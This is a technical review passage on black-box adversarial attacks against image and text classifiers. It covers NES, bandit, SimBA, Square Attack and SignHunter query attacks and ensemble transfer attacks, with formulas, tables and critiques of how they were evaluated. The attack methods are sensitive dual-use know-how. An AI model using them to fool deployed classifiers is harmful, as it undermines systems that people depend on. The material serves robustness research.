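Ilyas and colleagues also argue in *Prior Convictions* that NES is close to optimal when the attacker knows nothing about the gradient in advance. For a given set of random queries, it gives almost the same estimate as least squares, which has the lowest error of any method in that case. Real gradients have structure that an attacker can use. Ilyas and colleagues found that the gradients at successive steps of an attack have a cosine similarity of about 0.9, so the last estimate is a good first guess at the next. They also found that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients, so the attacker can estimate one value for each square tile of pixels.

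Their bandit attack uses both regularities. (In bandit optimisation, a player learns only the result of the move just made.) It keeps a running guess $v$ at the gradient, stored at tile resolution. Each round, it draws a random direction $u$ and compares two variants of the guess, $q_1 = v + \delta u$ and $q_2 = v - \delta u$:

$$v \leftarrow v + \eta\,\frac{L(x + \tau q_1) - L(x + \tau q_2)}{\tau\delta}\,u$$

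$L$ is the loss that the attacker wants to raise, and $\eta$, $\delta$ and $\tau$ are small constants. (The paper's pseudocode has the opposite sign, which would lower the loss.) The image then moves a short way along $v$, and the next round starts from the updated guess. Each round takes two queries, whereas an NES step takes 50. This is the $L_2$ version; the $L_\infty$ version uses a multiplicative update that keeps every value of $v$ between −1 and 1.

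They compared the methods by running untargeted attacks on Inception v3, using 10,000 ImageNet images and a limit of 10,000 queries per image. The last column below, which isn't in the paper, counts each failed attack as 10,000 queries.

| $L_\infty$ attack | Failure rate | Mean queries, successes only | Mean queries on images NES solved | Mean with failures at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 22.2% | 1,735 | 1,735 | 3,570 |
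| Bandit, reusing the last guess | 11.6% | 1,781 | 1,214 | 2,734 |
| Bandit, reusing the last guess and tiling | 4.6% | 1,117 | 703 | 1,526 |

Reusing the last guess takes 30% fewer queries on the images that NES could solve. The usual mean doesn't show this saving, because reusing the guess also solves many harder images, which raise its mean query count. Under an $L_2$ budget, the full bandit attack failed on 15.5% of images, compared with 34.4% for NES.

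### SimBA: add, subtract or discard

Even the optimality result for least squares is about estimating gradients, and an attacker may not need an estimate. Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, argue that if a decision boundary is close, almost any direction that leads towards it will do. Their attack, SimBA, starts with a set of orthonormal directions, meaning that each has length one and all are perpendicular to each other. It repeats the following steps:

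1. Pick an unused direction $q$ at random.
2. Query the current image plus $\epsilon q$. If the true class's probability falls, keep the change.
3. Otherwise query the current image minus $\epsilon q$, and keep that change if the probability falls.
4. If neither helps, discard $q$.

In the simplest version, each direction changes one colour value of one pixel. As a made-up example, suppose the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.90. The step size is $\epsilon$ = 0.2, the value Guo and colleagues used.

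| Direction | "Cat" after adding | "Cat" after subtracting | Result | Queries so far | $L_2$ change so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | – | add | 1 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.85 | subtract | 3 | 0.283 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.87 | discard | 5 | 0.283 |
| 4 | 0.80 | – | add | 6 | 0.346 |

The last column follows from Pythagoras. Because the directions are perpendicular and have length one, the squares of the accepted steps add up, and after $T$ accepted steps

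$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{T\epsilon^2} = \epsilon\sqrt{T}$$

The three accepted steps above give an $L_2$ norm of 0.2 × √3 = 0.346. An $L_2$ budget of 5 allows 625 accepted steps of 0.2, or 2,500 of 0.1, so halving the step size quadruples the number of steps allowed. The formula ignores clipping, which can only make the norm smaller.

A second version, SimBA-DCT, changes the image using smooth waves of brightness from the discrete cosine transform instead of changing single pixels. It starts with the lowest eighth of the frequencies.

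Guo and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 network on 1,000 ImageNet images that it had classified correctly. Untargeted SimBA succeeded on 98.6%, with a mean of 1,665 queries and a mean $L_2$ change of 3.98. SimBA-DCT succeeded on 97.8%, with a mean of 1,283 queries (1,232 in the paper's text) and a mean change of 3.06. The median query counts were lower, at 944 and 582, because a few difficult images raised the means. In targeted attacks, the pixel version of SimBA had a lower mean query count than SimBA-DCT (7,899 against 8,824) but a higher median (7,038 against 4,854). Searching low frequencies takes fewer queries on most images, but about 2.5% of the targeted SimBA-DCT attacks had still failed after 60,000 queries.

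### Searching the corners

SimBA builds its change from small steps, which makes sense under an $L_2$ budget because each step uses some of it. Under an $L_\infty$ budget, moving one value by the full $\epsilon$ doesn't reduce what is left for the others. *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, by Moon, An and Song, considers only images where every value has moved by exactly $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$, which are the corners of the allowed region. A gradient-sign step ends at a corner, and Moon and colleagues found that projected gradient descent mostly ends at or near one too.

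The attack must then choose the set $S$ of values to increase, and it decreases the rest. Trying every set is impossible, so the attack searches greedily. It adds to $S$ the value that raises the loss $F(S)$ most and repeats until no addition raises the loss. It then takes out any value whose removal raises the loss, and keeps alternating between adding and removing.

Greedy methods have guarantees when $F$ is submodular, which means that it has diminishing returns. For any sets $A \subseteq B$ and any value $e$ outside $B$,

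$$F(A \cup \{e\}) - F(A) \;\ge\; F(B \cup \{e\}) - F(B)$$

so that a value never helps more when added later than when added earlier. For a non-negative submodular function, this kind of local search reaches at least a third of the best possible value.

The attacker's loss doesn't satisfy the condition. Moon and colleagues give a counterexample with two inputs, both starting at 0, $\epsilon = 1$ and loss $\log(1 + e^{x_1 + x_2})$. With both inputs at $-1$, the loss is 0.127. Switching one to $1$ raises it to 0.693, a gain of 0.566, and switching the second raises it to 2.127, a gain of 1.434. The gains increase because cross-entropy is nearly flat when the classifier is confident and steepens as it becomes less confident. If the attacker used the margin, here $-(x_1 + x_2)$, each switch would lower it by exactly 2 and the condition would hold, but only because this toy classifier is linear,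 unlike real networks.

Moon and colleagues prove a weaker bound that allows for violations. Its correction term grows roughly with the square of the number of values, so the bound may guarantee nothing for a large image. Their experiments are better evidence. On 100 CIFAR-10 images and an adversarially trained network, the local search reached a slightly higher loss than white-box projected gradient descent.

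Submodularity also justifies a shortcut that saves most of the queries. The attack stores the last measured gain for each value and re-tests only the value with the highest stored gain. If its new gain still exceeds the stored gains of all the others, the attack accepts it without testing them. This is safe under diminishing returns because a stored gain is never lower than the current one. In this attack, however, gains can also grow, so it may overlook a value that has become useful. The attack also saves queries by starting with large square blocks of pixels, treating each block as a single value, and splitting the blocks into quarters as it goes. Most attacks finish while the blocks are still large.

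*There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, 2019) introduces SignHunter, which searches for the gradient's signs by halving. It starts with a random pattern of plus and minus signs, flips all of them, then each half, then each quarter, and so on, keeping every flip that raises the loss. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly prove that a complete pass does at least as well as the gradient-sign attack, provided that differences in the loss approximate its slope well. For a 224 by 224 image, a complete pass takes 524,288 queries, more than ZOO needs for a full gradient. In practice, most of the gain comes from the early flips of large regions. On MNIST, the attack needed an average of 12 queries to fool a standard network.

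### Random squares

The Square Attack (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) can change squares anywhere in the image, whereas Moon and colleagues fix a grid of blocks in advance. The attack starts by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each with a random $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ in every colour channel. Each round then picks a random square, sets the change in each of its colour channels to $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ at random, and uses one query to check the margin, keeping the result if the margin falls.

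The first squares cover 5% of the picture, or about 50 by 50 pixels in a 224 by 224 image. The attack halves that share eight times over 10,000 rounds, so the last squares are three pixels wide. Under an $L_2$ limit, the attack must reduce the change in one region to increase it in another. It picks two windows, erases the change in one and uses the freed amount to alter the other, which keeps the total change at the limit.

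Andriushchenko and colleagues compared $L_\infty$ attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, with $\epsilon$ = 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries. They ran the other attacks' code themselves, except for the parsimonious attack, whose result they took from its original paper. The mean query counts include only successful attacks.

| Attack | Inception v3: failures | Inception v3: mean queries | ResNet-50: failures | ResNet-50: mean queries |
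|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 3.4% | 957 | 1.4% | 727 |
| Parsimonious | 1.5% | 722 | – | – |
| SignHunter | 1.0% | 471 | 0.1% | 129 |
| Square Attack | 0.3% | 197 | 0.0% | 73 |

On a third network, VGG-16 with batch normalisation, the Square Attack needed a mean of 31 queries and a median of 1. So on at least half of the images, the initial random stripes fooled the network before the search began. That result is due as much to the network and the size of the changes allowed, about 13 brightness levels out of 255, as to the search.

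Large random changes also work when a network's gradients are misleading. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked an MNIST network that had been adversarially trained against $L_\infty$ changes, allowing an $L_2$ change of up to 2.5. The network still classified 36.0% of images correctly after projected gradient descent from 100 starting points, but only 2.4% after one run of the Square Attack. It classified 75.8% correctly after SimBA, which takes smaller steps.

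They prove that a variant of the attack, which draws a separate sign for every pixel in the square, eventually reaches a near-zero gradient. The proof assumes a smooth loss and no limit on the perturbation's size. It doesn't cover the actual attack, because a square of uniform colour can't make progress on some gradient patterns. For example, if the gradient's signs alternate like a fine checkerboard, the effects of the pixels in a two-by-two square cancel.

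### Why patches and waves beat single pixels

One reason is that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients, which the bandit attack also exploits. Suppose the loss has the same slope at all 100 pixels of a 10 by 10 patch. Moving them all in the same direction changes the loss 100 times as much as moving one, and still takes only one query. Random moves would mostly cancel out. SimBA's low-frequency waves benefit in a similar way. On ResNet-50, 98% of the low-frequency directions lowered the true class's probability when added or subtracted, compared with 73% of the single-pixel directions, and the drops were steeper.

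The design of convolutional networks is another reason. The first layer slides small filters across the picture, and each filter outputs a weighted sum of the pixels under it. A single pixel supplies only one term per colour to any of those sums, while a patch can change every term at once. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that for a fixed number of pixels, the shape closest to a square completely covers the most filter positions. With 2,500 pixels and a 7 by 7 filter, a 50 by 50 square covers 44 × 44 = 1,936 positions, and a 25 by 100 rectangle covers 19 × 94 = 1,786. The same number of scattered pixels would cover almost none. This shows how a change could have the largest effect on the first layer, but the proof does not cover what later layers do with that change.

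A controlled experiment on ResNet-50 supports both explanations. It varied only the shape of the changes that the Square Attack makes to an image. Every version succeeded on every image.

| What each round changes | Mean queries |
|---|---|
| Scattered pixels, each with its own signs | 401 |
| Scattered pixels, one sign per colour | 339 |
| A square, each pixel with its own signs | 153 |
| A rectangle, one sign per colour | 93 |
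| A square, one sign per colour | 73 |

Grouping the pixels more than halves the number of queries needed, even when their signs are random, and giving them the same sign halves it again. The gap between rectangles and squares is harder to interpret because the rectangles also varied randomly in area.

Smoothness explains only part of these results. The Square Attack's opening stripes alternate as rapidly as possible from left to right, yet starting with them instead of random noise reduced the mean from 91 queries to 73. Low frequencies also gave no advantage on the much smaller CIFAR-10 images, where Guo and colleagues measured means of 353 queries for SimBA-DCT and 322 for the pixel version. All these tests used convolutional networks, so they don't show whether patches help as much against other designs.

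### Superpixels and words

*SPARC* (Ho, Nguyen and Le, 2026) divides the image into superpixels, irregular regions of similar colour, whereas square patches don't depend on the image's content. The attack first hides random groups of superpixels and records the classifier's confidence to learn which regions the classifier relies on. It then applies a uniform change to each region, larger for the more important ones, working in small batches until the label changes. If that fails, it makes stronger changes to the top 5% of regions.

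The untargeted attack succeeded on 99.6% of 1,000 images that Inception v3 had classified correctly, with a mean of 72 queries, including those used to find the important regions. The targeted version succeeded on 65.7%, with a mean of 1,614 queries.

Ho and colleagues compare SPARC with five other attacks, but the comparison mixes perturbation sizes. For targeted attacks, the mean $L_2$ change ranges from 0.482 for SPARC to 12.0 for BABIES-DCT. SPARC's figure is puzzling because targeted attacks normally need larger changes than untargeted ones, yet Ho and colleagues report 2.622 for SPARC's untargeted attacks. The targeted figure is also close to the 0.37 that Chen and colleagues measured for an untargeted white-box attack on the same network design. SPARC's targeted figure needs an independent check before anyone relies on it.

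Score-only attacks also work on text. An attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount, as with a pixel, so the usual approach is to swap whole words and keep the swaps that lower the true class's score. Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025), in *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*, attacked sentiment classifiers, which judge whether a text is positive or negative. They used earlier data to build a dictionary of substitutions that tend to change the classifier's answer. The attack then succeeded 99.70% of the time with an average of 27.49 queries, over 30% fewer than its closest competitor. That average doesn't include the effort of obtaining the earlier data. It also isn't comparable with query counts for images, because a text has far fewer parts to change and swapping a single word can alter its meaning.

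### What a query count leaves out

Leaving failed images out of the average query count can reverse a ranking of attacks, as it nearly did for the bandit attack. With an $L_2$ budget of 5 on Inception v3, SimBA-DCT averaged 651 queries and the Square Attack 1,100, but SimBA-DCT failed on 35.5% of the images and the Square Attack on 7.1%. On the images that these two attacks and the bandit attack all solved, SimBA-DCT averaged 647 queries and the Square Attack 352.

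The limit on the size of the change matters just as much. SimBA is designed to keep its change small but has no fixed limit, and Guo and colleagues counted successes regardless of the size of the change. When Andriushchenko and colleagues counted only changes of at most 5, SimBA-DCT's failure rate on ResNet-50 was 12.7%, compared with 2.2% in the original test. They had also changed some of SimBA-DCT's settings, so the limit may not account for the whole difference.

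The same attack can need several times as many queries under different settings. Guo and colleagues ran the bandit attack on ResNet-50 with its default settings and got a mean of 5,251 queries and a success rate of 80.5%. Its creators had reported 993 queries and 90.3%, and Andriushchenko and colleagues, using the settings suggested for it, got 939 and 93.2%. Researchers have more reason to tune their own attack carefully than a rival's, though the bandit attack's creators tuned both their own method and NES by trying many combinations of settings. A real attacker would also need queries for tuning, and no published mean includes them. The Square Attack has an advantage here because its mean on ResNet-50 stayed below 140 queries as the starting size of the squares varied from 1.25% to 40% of the picture.

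Bugs in attack code also affect the reported results. The bandit attack's code skipped a normalisation step when it selected the images that the network classified correctly, so the attack ran on the wrong set. After Andriushchenko and colleagues fixed this, its $L_\infty$ failure rate on VGG-16 was 2.0%, compared with 8.4% in the original paper. Comparisons are more reliable when one group runs every attack under the same settings, as in the benchmark BlackboxBench.

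## Transfer experiments with one source network and with several

Transfer attacks avoid the query costs of score-only searches, but most of the early evidence for transfer came from small networks that read handwritten digits. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-Box Attacks*, ran the first large controlled test on ImageNet networks. (They are a different team from the Liu and colleagues who studied defensive distillation.)

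### Five networks and 100 images

Liu and colleagues used five networks that others had trained: ResNet-50, ResNet-101, ResNet-152, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They randomly chose 100 images from the ImageNet validation set that all five networks classified correctly. Every pair of networks was therefore tested on the same images, and any errors were due to the attack. However, this filter removes difficult images. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 networks, and only 327 of 1,000 images passed the same filter.

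The attack adjusts the pixel values over 100 steps with Adam, an optimisation method normally used to train networks. The untargeted version minimises $-\log(1 - F_y(x'))$, which lowers the true class's probability. The targeted version minimises $-\log F_t(x')$, which raises the probability of a chosen class $t$. The researchers picked $t$ by hand for each image, so that its meaning was far from that of the true class. They measured the size of a change by its root mean square (RMS), with pixel values from 0 to 255:

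$$\mathrm{RMS} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x'_i - x_i)^2}$$

The attack had no fixed perturbation budget. Its objective included a penalty for large changes, but Liu and colleagues set that penalty's weight to zero and controlled the size of the changes through Adam's learning rate.

### One surrogate, untargeted

With a low learning rate, the changes had an RMS of 1.2 to 1.6. The surrogate misclassified every altered image, but the other networks still classified 84% to 100% of them correctly. Liu and colleagues then raised the RMS to about 23. The table shows how often each target misclassified the resulting images.

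| Surrogate | ResNet-152 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 100% | 87% | 82% | 81% | 89% |
| ResNet-101 | 81% | 100% | 79% | 79% | 88% |
| ResNet-50 | 77% | 80% | 100% | 79% | 82% |
| VGG-16 | 78% | 83% | 83% | 100% | 95% |
| GoogLeNet | 61% | 62% | 66% | 81% | 100% |

The average over the 20 pairs of different networks is 80%. Random noise of about the same RMS made the networks misclassify only 14% to 33% of images, so the attack did much more than degrade the image. A stricter control would have been to add the change computed for one image to a different image, since that change has the same texture as a real attack.

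A single large step along the surrogate's gradient transferred about as well as 100 steps of Adam, averaging 82%. The gradient-sign version averaged 74%. On the surrogate, the single gradient step did slightly worse than Adam, failing on up to 5% of images.

The networks also tended to make the same mistakes. When two networks both misclassified an image built on VGG-16, they gave the same wrong label 13% to 40% of the time, although there are 999 possible wrong labels. Some labels were common overall. For example, VGG-16 labeled 15% of these images as a jigsaw puzzle, but two networks that each independently gave that label to 15% of images would agree on it only about 2% of the time. Some of the agreement may come from similar classes that networks confuse anyway.

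### One surrogate, targeted

The targeted attack always produced the chosen label on the surrogate, but on any other network it did so for at most 4% of the images. Raising the RMS to about 31 increased the highest rate to only 5%. One-step attacks rarely produced the chosen label even on the surrogate.

Targeted transfer is rarer than untargeted transfer, but it is better evidence that two networks share something specific. This is because general damage to an image would hardly ever produce the chosen label, and random noise never did.

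The 4% figure depends on the attack as well as the networks. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, got much better results from single surrogates while changing each pixel value by at most 16 levels. They ran the attack for 300 steps and combined three existing techniques for improving transfer. The most useful one randomly resizes and pads the image at each step, so that the change can't rely on the surrogate's response to one exact version of the image. The chosen label transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 for 42.6% of images when the attack used the usual cross-entropy loss, and for 72.5% when it maximised that label's logit instead.

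Zhao and colleagues explain the advantage of the logit by differentiating the cross-entropy loss with respect to it:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial Z_t}\big(-\log F_t\big) = F_t - 1$$

As $F_t$ approaches 1, this gradient approaches zero, whereas the gradient of the logit stays constant. The shrinking gradient can't be the whole explanation, because the attack normalises each gradient and then uses only the sign of the running total, so smaller gradients shouldn't slow it down. The two losses also have gradients in different directions, since cross-entropy uses part of each step to lower the surrogate's logits for competing classes, which may not be the target's strongest competitors.

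Targeted transfer still failed for many pairs of networks. The logit attack succeeded on at most 13.2% of images when VGG-16 or Inception-v3 was the surrogate, and on at most 9.4% when Inception-v3 was the target.

### Attacking several networks at once

Liu and colleagues reasoned that an image that fools several networks is more likely to fool another one. For $k$ surrogates, their targeted attack minimises

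$$-\log\left(\sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha_i F_t^{(i)}(x')\right) + \lambda\, d(x, x')$$

where $F_t^{(i)}$ is the probability that surrogate $i$ gives to the chosen class, the weights $\alpha_i$ are all $1/k$, and $d$ is the size of the change. They again set $\lambda$ to zero. At each step, they computed a separate Adam update for each surrogate and added the updates together.

This loss can be low even when one surrogate gives the chosen class a very low probability. If three surrogates give the class a probability of 0.99 and the fourth gives it 0.0001, the average is 0.74 and the loss is only 0.30. The fourth network's own loss would be 9.2. This may be why some finished images failed on networks in the ensemble. Surrogates can also be combined by averaging their logits or their losses.

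To test transfer, they left out each of the five networks in turn, attacked the other four together, and tried the resulting images on the held-out network.

| Held-out model | Gives the chosen label | Has it in its top five | Ensemble members give the chosen label | Held-out accuracy after the untargeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 38% | 87% | 70–97% | 0% |
| ResNet-101 | 43% | 88% | 69–98% | 1% |
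| ResNet-50 | 46% | 86% | 77–99% | 2% |
| VGG-16 | 24% | 51% | 63–78% | 6% |
| GoogLeNet | 11% | 32% | 83–99% | 5% |

The increase from at most 5% to between 11% and 46% is the paper's main result, and for most of the networks it is too large to be due to chance. Differences within the table are less certain, because each rate comes from only 100 images, which gives the higher rates a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The three ResNets could easily be equally vulnerable. A measured accuracy of 0% is compatible with a true accuracy of up to 3%.

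For untargeted attacks, the ensemble did better with smaller changes, at an RMS of about 17 instead of 23. VGG-16 alone brought GoogLeNet's accuracy down to 5%, the same as the ensemble did, though it needed a larger change. This result contradicts Liu and colleagues' own statement that no single-surrogate attack had brought a target's accuracy below 12%.

One-step attacks gained much less from the ensemble. Targeted one-step attacks still produced the chosen label on a held-out model for at most 1% of images. Liu and colleagues also tried some of the optimised images on Clarifai's commercial classifier, with partial success.

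### Did larger changes cause the improvement?

The targeted ensemble images had an RMS of about 30, versus about 23 in the main single-surrogate comparison. The paper's appendix also reports the single-surrogate attack at an RMS of about 31, where the chosen label still transferred for at most 5% of images. So the improvement came from the ensemble, not the larger perturbations, at least with this attack.

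The absolute size is a bigger problem. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes 16 levels as the common limit today on the change to any one value. The RMS of a change can't exceed its largest change to any one value, so this limit rules out an RMS of 30, and even the RMS of 17 for the untargeted ensemble images. For a 224 by 224 image, an RMS of 30 is an $L_2$ change of about 46 on the 0–1 scale, about nine times the limit of 5 in the comparison of SimBA-DCT and the Square Attack.

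The size of the change has a large effect on untargeted transfer. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used seven attacks to make adversarial images on ResNet-50 and tested them on three newer networks. The best attack succeeded on 71.9% of images with a limit of 16 levels, but the highest rate with a limit of 4 was 14.3%. Ordinary projected gradient descent averaged 6.2% even with a limit of 16, so the 80% that Liu and colleagues found is a poor estimate of how often a basic attack will succeed against current networks.

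Wang, Ge and colleagues re-ran the plain ensemble with changes limited to 16 levels. They used four convolutional surrogates and tested the images on four networks that are partly or wholly transformers, which divide an image into patches and compare the patches with one another. The untargeted attack succeeded on 32% to 68% of images, and the targeted attack on less than 1%. These rates are much lower than the original ones, but the type of network attacked was also different, so we can't tell how much of the drop comes from the smaller image changes.

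### Relatives in the ensemble

Three of the five networks are ResNets, so when one of them was held out, the ensemble still contained the other two. The held-out ResNets gave the chosen label for 38% to 46% of images, compared with 24% for VGG-16 and 11% for GoogLeNet, neither of which had a closely related network in the set.

ResNets may also be easier targets. *TREND* (2020) found that they were more susceptible to transfer attacks than VGG networks, and *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?* (Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon, 2023) also describes them as fairly easy targets. But in Liu and colleagues' untargeted tests with a single surrogate, the three ResNets misclassified 74% to 78% of the images built on other networks, less than VGG-16 (80%) and GoogLeNet (89%). This makes the presence of related networks among the sources a more plausible explanation, though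 untargeted results may not carry over to targeted attacks.

The ensemble also contained three designs when a ResNet was left out, but only two when VGG-16 or GoogLeNet was left out. A cleaner test would have used just one ResNet.

Zhao and colleagues criticise this kind of test for being too easy. In the common version, which uses six networks from two broad families, attacks with three losses all averaged 84% to 88% targeted success after 100 steps, so the test barely separated them. They therefore added a test in which the held-out model has no close relative in the ensemble, and the logit attack did clearly better than the other two there. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) lists the four networks in that design as ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, VGG-16 and Inception-v3. In *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022), the logit attack succeeded on 29.1% to 82.3% of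 images across four held-out models, averaging 65.9%. Attacks on an ensemble can therefore transfer a chosen label even when the ensemble contains no close relative of the target, though these attacks were stronger than the one Liu and colleagues used.

### Gradients and decision boundaries

Liu and colleagues also looked for geometric reasons why the images transfer. For each pair of networks, they averaged the gradient alignment over the images. The averages ranged from 0.01 to 0.04, so the gradients were almost perpendicular, though random directions would be even closer to perpendicular. This is surprising if transfer depends on networks sharing a gradient direction, as Goodfellow and colleagues had suggested from work on smaller images.

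The decision boundaries looked much more alike. To draw them, Liu and colleagues changed a photograph of an anemone fish by different amounts along two perpendicular directions, VGG-16's gradient and a random direction. This gives a plane of images, and each network assigns a label to every point on it. The correctly labeled region had a similar shape for all five networks. It was narrower along the gradient than along the random direction, so a big enough step along VGG-16's gradient took the image out of every network's correct region. For all three ResNets, the first wrong label along the gradient was "orange".

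The region that VGG-16 classified correctly also had a small hole where its label was wrong. The other networks had no such hole, so an attack that stopped there would fool only VGG-16. This may partly explain why the smallest changes transferred poorly.

No network assigned more than 21 different labels in the plane, and three assigned 10 or fewer. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so at least 97.9% of them were missing for each network. A one-step attack searches only one line, which helps explain why it almost never reaches a chosen class.

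In a second plane, one direction led towards a targeted image that they had built on every network except ResNet-101. The regions with the chosen label lined up well for the four surrogates, and ResNet-101 had a much smaller one in nearly the same place. These pictures show how transfer can happen, but not how common the pattern is, because both planes start from the same photograph and the researchers chose directions in which an attack was already likely to work.

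### What a transfer matrix can show about cause

With the same images and attack throughout, a table of surrogates against targets can show whether the choice of networks matters. Adversarial images built on GoogLeNet fooled ResNet-152 61% of the time, but those built on ResNet-152 fooled GoogLeNet 89% of the time. A symmetric measure of similarity, such as gradient alignment, can't explain this gap alone because it is the same in both directions. GoogLeNet may also be more fragile, since it misclassified 33% of the images with random noise, while ResNet-152 misclassified 17%.

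The effect of similarity between networks is harder to isolate. Liu and colleagues point out that a ResNet isn't necessarily the best surrogate for another ResNet. On average, adversarial examples made on one ResNet fooled another 81% of the time, and examples made on VGG-16 fooled ResNets just as often. But examples made on GoogLeNet fooled them only 63% of the time, so the conclusion depends on VGG-16, which may just be a good surrogate in general. Across the 306 pairs of networks in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, VGG networks were the best surrogates for every attack.

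In larger matrices, attacks do transfer better within families than between them. In the same study, an iterated attack transferred almost perfectly between ResNets of different depths, between DenseNets and between VGG networks, but often did much worse across families. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) found transfer rates above 90% between two VGG networks, nearly twice the rates for other designs. *BlackboxBench* (2023) also found substantial transfer within every family and more varied results between families. Maho and colleagues found exceptions in a matrix of 48 networks. For instance, EfficientNet-B0 was a better surrogate for the larger of two MixNets than the smaller MixNet was.

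Even a consistent family advantage doesn't prove that architecture causes transfer, because networks in a family often share a training recipe and an input size as well as their building blocks. Wang, Zheng and colleagues compared two ResNet-50 networks, one of them adversarially trained, with perturbations limited to 4 levels. Examples made by projected gradient descent on the ordinary network fooled the adversarially trained one on 0.4% of images, and the reverse attack succeeded on 5.6%, so sharing an architecture was not enough for reliable transfer. The matrix of Liu and colleagues can't separate these factors because it has only one trained copy of each design. All five of its networks were also trained on ImageNet, so it doesn't measure transfer to targets trained on other data.

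Success rates also mix up the direction of a change with its size. Maho and colleagues separate the two by taking the direction from the surrogate and finding the smallest step along it that fools the target. If $D_{s,t}$ is the average size of that step, they score the surrogate by

$$T_{s,t} = \frac{D_{\text{label}} - D_{s,t}}{D_{\text{label}} - D_{\text{white}}}$$

where $D_{\text{white}}$ is the average change that white-box attacks on the target need, and $D_{\text{label}}$ is the average for label-only attacks with 2,000 queries. A score of 1 means that the surrogate is as useful as access to the target itself, and a score of 0 means that it is no better than a label-only attack. Suppose the white-box attacks need a change of 1 and the label-only attacks need 10. A surrogate that needs 4 then scores 0.67, and one that needs 12 scores −0.22.

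On 100 images that all 48 networks classified correctly, the average score was below zero when the attacker picked an unrelated surrogate at random. Choosing the best surrogate for each image raised it to about 0.5. Both scores overestimate how well a pure transfer attack would do, because finding the smallest successful step takes a few queries to the target, which a pure transfer attack can't make.

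## Experiments on combining surrogates and adding more of them

The 2016 ImageNet experiment averaged the surrogates' probabilities, but an attacker can also average their logits or losses, weight some surrogates more heavily, or use different ones at each step. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) compared the three kinds of averaging and introduced a momentum update that many later ensemble attacks use.

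### The momentum update

An ordinary iterated gradient-sign attack uses only the newest gradient at each step. The momentum attack keeps a running total $g$ of past gradients and moves along its sign:

$$g_{N+1} = \mu g_N + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_N, y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_N, y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{N+1} = x_N + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{N+1})$$

The denominator is the sum of the gradient's absolute values, so every step adds a gradient of the same size. The constant $\mu$ sets how fast old gradients fade. Dong and colleagues used $\mu$ = 1, so old gradients don't fade. With $T$ steps, they set $\alpha = \epsilon/T$.

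Suppose one pixel's gradients over four steps are 3, −1, 2 and −1, in arbitrary units. The ordinary attack moves the pixel up, down, up and down, which returns it to where it started. The momentum attack follows the sign of the running total, which is 3, 2, 4 and then 3, so it moves the pixel up all four times and uses the whole budget.

Dong and colleagues tested the momentum attack on 1,000 ImageNet images, using Inception v3 as the surrogate and changing each pixel by up to 16 levels. The attack fooled three other ordinary networks on 36% to 49% of the images, compared with 16% to 23% for the iterated attack without momentum and 25% to 28% for a single large step. The researchers think the iterated attack gets stuck in small regions where only the surrogate is wrong, like the hole in VGG-16's correct region, and that the momentum attack's steadier steps escape them.

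They also mention a less interesting explanation, that steadier steps produce a larger $L_2$ change. The pixel example above shows how that happens within the same $L_\infty$ budget. Their tests under an $L_2$ budget don't rule this out, because there too the steps add up to the full budget only if they all point the same way. A fairer comparison would match the sizes of the final changes.

### Averaging probabilities, logits or losses

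Take a targeted attack on two surrogates that currently give the chosen class probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. Averaging the probabilities gives a loss of

$$-\log\frac{0.99 + 0.01}{2} \approx 0.69$$

and averaging the losses gives

$$\frac{-\log 0.99 - \log 0.01}{2} \approx 2.31$$

The first can never exceed the second, by Jensen's inequality.

The gradient shows where the attack puts its effort. Writing $J_k = -\log F_t^{(k)}$ for surrogate $k$'s own loss,

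$$\nabla\left[-\log \frac{1}{K}\sum_k F_t^{(k)}\right] = \sum_k \frac{F_t^{(k)}}{\sum_j F_t^{(j)}}\,\nabla J_k$$

Each surrogate's weight is proportional to the probability it already gives the chosen class, so the fooled surrogate gets 99% of the weight and the other gets 1%. Averaging the losses would weight them equally.

In practice the imbalance is smaller, because each surrogate's own slope with respect to the chosen class's logit, $F_t^{(k)} - 1$, is near zero once that surrogate is fooled. Multiplying these slopes by the weights shows how strongly each rule pushes that logit. The last row assumes only two classes, so that the two surrogates' logit margins cancel.

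| What the attack averages | Push on the fooled surrogate | Push on the other |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| Losses | 0.005 | 0.495 |
| Logits | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The total push matters little because the attack normalises its gradients, but how the push is divided between the surrogates matters a lot. Averaging the losses puts 99% of it on the surrogate that hasn't been fooled. Averaging the probabilities divides it evenly, and if the fooled surrogate's probability were 0.9 instead of 0.99, that surrogate would get about nine times as much as the other.

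In an untargeted attack, the attacker instead wants to raise the loss on the true class, so a surrogate that gives that class a probability of 0.99 still has to be fooled. Averaging the losses then puts 99% of the push on the surrogate that is already wrong. Averaging losses should therefore work better than averaging probabilities in targeted attacks and worse in untargeted ones.

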